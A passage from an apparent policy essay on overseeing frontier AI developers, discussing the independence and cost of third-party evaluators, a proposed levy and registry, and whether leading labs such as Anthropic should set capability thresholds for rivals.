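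In the voluntary version, each company would make that choice itself. Dave Karpf, who writes about the manifestos of technology executives, doubts that such evaluators could stay independent. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much from Anthropic or its funders, they depend on the company they are judging. If they earn a fifth as much while working alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

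Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. Amodei had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

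Anthropic's draft bill fixes some of this. The Commerce Department would keep the registry of evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The laboratories could still pay the evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the results. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest, with some justification, because even an evaluator with a fixed fee wants the company to hire it again.

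METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that companies and the government should share more with the public about capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Publication would especially help followers, because a company with no evaluator inside OpenAI could still read what an evaluator there had found.

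Cost matters less than independence for a large follower but could be a serious problem for a small one. Suppose each company needs ten evaluators at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. That would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a leader with $50 billion and 0.8% for a follower with $500 million, but 20% for a start-up with $20 million.

A levy would share the cost more fairly. Evaluating the leader and the $500 million follower costs $8 million in total. If both pay the same share of their revenue, the leader pays about $7.92 million and the follower about $79,000. The regulator could collect the money and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company hired its own. Congress did something similar for accounting after Enron's collapse, when it created a board to oversee auditors and funded it mainly through fees on listed companies, with larger companies paying more. Those companies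 still choose and pay their own auditors, however.

If only a few hundred people understand frontier training well, and the leaders employ most of them, registered evaluators will be scarce at first, even with ample funding. A follower that needed one before it could start a training run might have to wait behind companies with several models to test. The regulator could prevent this by guaranteeing each developer an evaluation date, or by letting a run go ahead if no evaluator was available by a set date. The second rule would be fairer to the follower but would leave some runs unchecked.

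### Should the leaders set the pace?

Karpf doubts that leading companies should have this authority. He believes Amodei is sincere about the danger, but Anthropic was winning the race when he wrote, and it did not delay its stock market listing. Karpf thinks each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. The February change to its pause clause partly supports that prediction. Karpf would rather the government enforced the law more aggressively and held companies liable for the harm they cause.

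Amodei's defenders can answer that in late 2026 nobody else was setting a pace for AI development. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Congress had passed none of the bills. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could stop being morally bound. Liability and FTC enforcement usually come after the harm, which is too late if it is as large as Amodei fears. If the leading companies had waited for a government to act, they would have continued at full speed. Amodei was also asking for a law that would let officials block Anthropic's own training runs, which is evidence against the charge that the company wants only to regulate itself.

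This is a good defence of a company that slows its own work. Anthropic did not need permission to delay its next model, and the subscribers who sued it do not claim otherwise. The same argument is a much weaker defence of leading companies deciding what their rivals may build, because the urgency that justifies acting first does not make them fair judges of a competitor.

Trailing developers could have a formal part in those decisions. The body that sets capability thresholds could balance leading and trailing developers, as the ozone fund's committee balances rich and developing countries, and include public members with no stake in either group. A trailing developer such as Mistral could then object before a threshold stopped it. But the body could deadlock while somebody was training a dangerous model, so it would need a default rule. Leading and trailing developers would probably disagree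 about whether the default should be to continue or to stop.
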